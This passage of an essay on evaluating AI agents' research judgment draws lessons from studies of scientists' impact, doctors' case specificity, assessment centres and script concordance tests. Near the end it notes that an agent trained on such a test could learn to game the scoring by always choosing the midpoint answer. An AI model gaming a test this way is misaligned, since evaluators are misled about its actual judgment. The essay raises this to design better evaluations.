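Reputation could also raise Q. *Reputation and Impact in Academic Careers* (2013) found that an author's reputation affects how quickly papers gather citations, although the effect becomes negligible for highly cited papers. Q is based on the average log of citations across all of a scientist's papers, so it depends heavily on the ordinary papers for which reputation matters. *Success in creative careers depends little on product quality* (2020) found that popular writers keep producing popular books, but readers don't rate those books higher than unknown ones. A high Q may therefore reflect skill at marketing.

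The evidence on collaborators is mixed. *Early coauthorship with top scientists predicts success in academic careers* compared matched pairs of junior researchers and found that those who had written a paper with a top scientist kept an advantage in impact. But Sinatra and colleagues found that removing any one collaborator changed Q little. *Untangling the network effects of productivity and prominence among scientists* estimated the own contribution of each of 198,202 researchers to the chance of a highly cited paper. After controlling for collaborators, it found that these contributions still varied widely, with a standard deviation twice the average. Collaborators therefore don't explain most of the variation, but the rest could reflect resources or technical skill.

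Evaluators can rule out several of these explanations when they study agents. An evaluator can start an agent on 20 projects with no memory of the others, give it the same budget each time and hide its name from the reviewers. If it still does better than another agent, early luck and reputation can't be the reason. To separate choice from execution, the evaluator can have the same program carry out the experiments both agents chose, as Jaffe and Sherburn did.

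The 18 percent figure for physicists doesn't apply to AI agents, because the balance of skill and luck depends on the tasks and on which agents take part. An agent that keeps notes between projects could also build on early luck, much as a scientist does. Evaluators could test this by giving identical copies of an agent different early results and checking whether their later choices diverge.

### Doctors from one case to the next

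Research on doctors suggests more specific abilities. In *Medical Problem Solving* (1978), Elstein, Shulman and Sprafka reported that a doctor's performance on one case predicted little about performance on the next. This finding, which became known as case specificity, changed the field because earlier research had concentrated on general problem-solving ability. The usual explanation is that diagnosis depends on knowledge of the particular disease. This explanation resembles Sourbut's account of research taste, in which good instincts come from experience in a domain.

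A weak correlation between doctors' scores on two cases doesn't rule out a general ability, because one case is a very short test. If each case score has a reliability of 0.4, a true correlation of 0.5 would show up as 0.2. The average score over 16 cases that correlate at 0.2 would have a reliability of 0.8.

*How specific is case specificity?* tested the usual explanation for doctors' inconsistency across cases, which is that they know some diseases better than others. It separated differences between cases from differences between the questions within a case, and found that most of the inconsistency was between questions about the same case. Knowledge of the disease can't be the whole explanation, because a doctor who answered one question about a heart patient well should then also do well on the others. Part of what looks like case specificity may be the unreliability of single questions.

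An ordinary exam can't separate unreliability from a real difference in skill at two questions, because a doctor who answers the same question again will remember it. An evaluator can do this with agents. Suppose two agents each make the right choice half the time over 40 decisions, and the evaluator reruns every decision 20 times:

- **Agent A** is right in about 10 of the 20 reruns of each decision. Its judgment is equally unreliable everywhere.
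- **Agent B** is right in all 20 reruns of half the decisions and in none of the others. It has consistent strengths and weaknesses.

Both agents would score about 50 percent on an exam that included each question only once. The reruns show the difference, and the evaluator can then check whether agent B's strengths cluster by field, project or type of decision. The reruns should include small changes in wording.

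The medical results shouldn't be used to predict how much an AI agent's judgment will vary from one topic to another. Doctors specialise and see a limited range of patients, while a language model is trained on text from nearly every field. Its knowledge may therefore be more even than a doctor's, although training on accounts of failed experiments may not teach it when to abandon an experiment.

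### Job candidates across exercises

Employers have tried to measure judgment and related qualities directly in assessment centres. Candidates for a job or promotion go through several exercises, such as a group discussion and a meeting with an actor playing a difficult employee. After each exercise, trained assessors rate them on qualities such as leadership and communication. If these qualities are stable traits, a candidate who shows strong leadership in one exercise should tend to show it in the others.

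By contrast, Sackett and Dreher (1982) found that ratings in three assessment centres clustered by exercise instead of by the quality being rated, as Dewberry (2024) recounts in *Assessment centers do not measure competencies*. Critics objected that the three centres were unusual and the analysis unsuitable. *A further examination of the constructs underlying assessment center ratings* then found that ratings also clustered mainly by exercise in two new datasets and three studies by other researchers.

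Putka and Hoffman (2013), in *Clarifying the Contribution of Assessee-, Dimension-, Exercise-, and Assessor-Related Effects*, examined the pattern in much more detail, using 633 candidates for supervisor jobs. A different pair of assessors rated each candidate in each exercise, after 32 hours of training. Across the three groups of candidates, the average correlations were:

- 0.19 to 0.25 between ratings of the same quality in different exercises
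- 0.60 to 0.63 between ratings of different qualities in the same exercise
- 0.17 to 0.22 between ratings of different qualities in different exercises

In a multitrait-multimethod matrix, this would look much like the failing example. How a candidate communicated in one exercise predicts their communication in the next barely better than it predicts any other quality.

Putka and Hoffman also split the variance in ratings into components, as described earlier for agents, tasks and raters. The table shows the components for a single rating and for a quality's score averaged over three exercises.

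| Source of differences between candidates | Single rating | Average over three exercises |
|---|---|---|
| General performance | 17% | 34% |
| The quality itself, in every exercise | 1% | 2% |
| Performance in a particular exercise | 35% | 23% |
| A quality in a particular exercise | 23% | 15% |
| Assessors and other error | 23% | 26% |

These results qualify the original finding by showing that there is a general factor, since some candidates do better across exercises and qualities. In the four variance studies that Dewberry reviews, this factor accounts for 32 to 53 percent of the variance in averaged scores, compared with 1 or 2 percent for the stable qualities.

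Candidates can also be consistently strong on a particular quality in a particular exercise. Putka and Hoffman give the example of influencing others, which may require persuasive arguments in a group but rewards and feedback in a private meeting. They see this as a reason to keep rating the qualities, whereas Dewberry concludes that employers should stop using assessment centres to measure them. Hoffman, Melchers and colleagues (2011), in *Exercises and Dimensions Are the Currency of Assessment Centers*, take a middle position. In four samples, they found support for a model that combines a general factor, exercises and a few broad qualities.

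A rating can be reliable and still predict little about a candidate's next performance. When two assessors watch the same exercise and rate the same quality, their ratings should correlate at about 0.77. If the second assessor watches a different exercise, the expected correlation falls to 0.18. Similarly, two experts who read one project log may agree closely on how well an agent decides when to stop, but their agreement doesn't show that the agent would stop at the right time in another project.

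An overall score that averages all the qualities is more useful, but based on Putka and Hoffman's figures, it would need about nine exercises to reach a reliability of 0.8 across exercises, even if assessors never disagreed.

The reason the exercises matter so much is less clear. Very little of the variance came from individual assessors favouring particular candidates overall. But both assessors watched the same performance, so a confident opening could have raised all their ratings. Each candidate also attempted each exercise only once, so luck could account for part of the effect.

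Evaluators can run an agent through the same exercise many times and have each expert rate a different run. If the agent's ratings vary as much between runs of one exercise as between exercises, the apparent exercise effect is mostly due to chance.

The size of the general factor is harder to apply to AI models, because candidates for similar jobs in one organisation probably differ less from each other than AI models that range from weak to very strong. The factor could include general intelligence and fluent speech as well as judgment.

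### Tests with more than one acceptable answer

Medical educators have also had to score decisions that have no certain right answer. In a script concordance test, examinees consider a possible diagnosis, learn a new fact and judge how it changes the diagnosis. *Examining the effects of gaming and guessing on script concordance test scores* (Lubarsky, Dory and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a doctor who suspects that a woman with weakness on her left side has a brain abscess, then learns that she had dental work a month ago. The examinee answers on a scale from −2 (almost ruled out) through 0 (no change) to +2 (almost certain).

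A panel of experts answers the same question, and each answer earns credit in proportion to how many of them chose it. The most popular answer earns full credit. Suppose 15 experts answer the abscess question:

| Answer | Experts who chose it | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 4 | 4/8 = 0.5 |
| +1 | 8 | 8/8 = 1 |
| +2 | 3 | 3/8 = 0.375 |

This could work well for research judgment. The agent that had tried three data filters without success could face a similar question: "You suspect that poor training data is holding the score back. Three filters have made no difference. How does this change your suspicion?" If the panel were split, several answers would earn partial credit, whereas a forced-choice test would mark some reasonable answers wrong.

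But the scoring can reward caution more than knowledge. Suppose the panel leans towards "more likely" on half the questions, with the numbers in the table, and towards "less likely" on the other half, with the same numbers reversed. An examinee who always answers 0 scores 50 percent, while one who gets the direction right every time but always chooses −2 or +2 scores 37.5 percent.

Lineberry, Kreiter and Bordage (2013), in *Threats to validity in the use and interpretation of script concordance test scores*, found in real data that examinees could greatly increase their scores on script concordance tests by avoiding the ends of the scale. Someone who chose the midpoint every time would have outscored most of those who used the scale as intended. They also found that studies of the tests' reliability had generally ignored how much scores would change with a different panel or if examinees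 retook the test.

The result for the midpoint came from one test with a panel of only eight. Lubarsky and colleagues repeated the check on three tests with panels of 16 to 42 experts:

| Test | Average score | Always answering 0 | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiation oncology | 59.3 | 52.2 | 35.8 |
| Neurology | 67.9 | 53.2 | 35.9 |
| General surgery | 68.1 | 51.7 | 42.6 |

Always answering 0 no longer beat the average examinee, but it scored much higher than guessing. In radiation oncology, it scored slightly above the medical students' average of 51.6. Lubarsky and colleagues found no sign that real examinees used this strategy. An agent trained on such a test would be more likely to discover it, because training reinforces whatever raises the score.

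Removing questions on which most experts answer 0 reduces the advantage. In radiation oncology, these questions had to fall from 24 percent of the test to below 7 percent before the strategy scored two standard deviations below the average. But the test then gives less evidence of whether examinees can recognise irrelevant information, which is also part of research judgment. For example, an agent should be able to ignore a small change in the score that is probably noise.

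Lineberry and colleagues recommended a three-point scale, according to *Assessment methods in medical specialist assessments in the DACH region*. But Lubarsky and colleagues found that random guessing scored 8 to 15 points higher on a three-point scale than on a five-point one. Whichever scale an evaluator uses, it would be sensible to publish the agents' scores alongside those of programs that guess or always choose the midpoint.

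Even with better scoring methods, scores still depend on the panel. *Pain Management in Older Adults* (2026), which used answers from 13 geriatricians as its scoring key, notes that scores reflect agreement with pooled expert opinion, not an external standard. When testing agents, evaluators can sometimes check the panel's answers by running the next experiment many times and seeing which interpretation was closest to the results.

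Replacing the experts with copies of a strong model would be misleading, even though copies are cheap and tend to agree, because answers from one model probably share many of the same mistakes. *How does AI perform compared to human expert panels* reports that 24 experts reached agreement on 78 percent of 180 pathology questions. Five answers from GPT-4, an old model, agreed on 93 percent, even at the most random setting tested.

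The same applies when the agent takes the test. Rerunning one agent a thousand times can measure its judgment very precisely, but it provides only one data point about whether agents that choose good projects also know when to stop.
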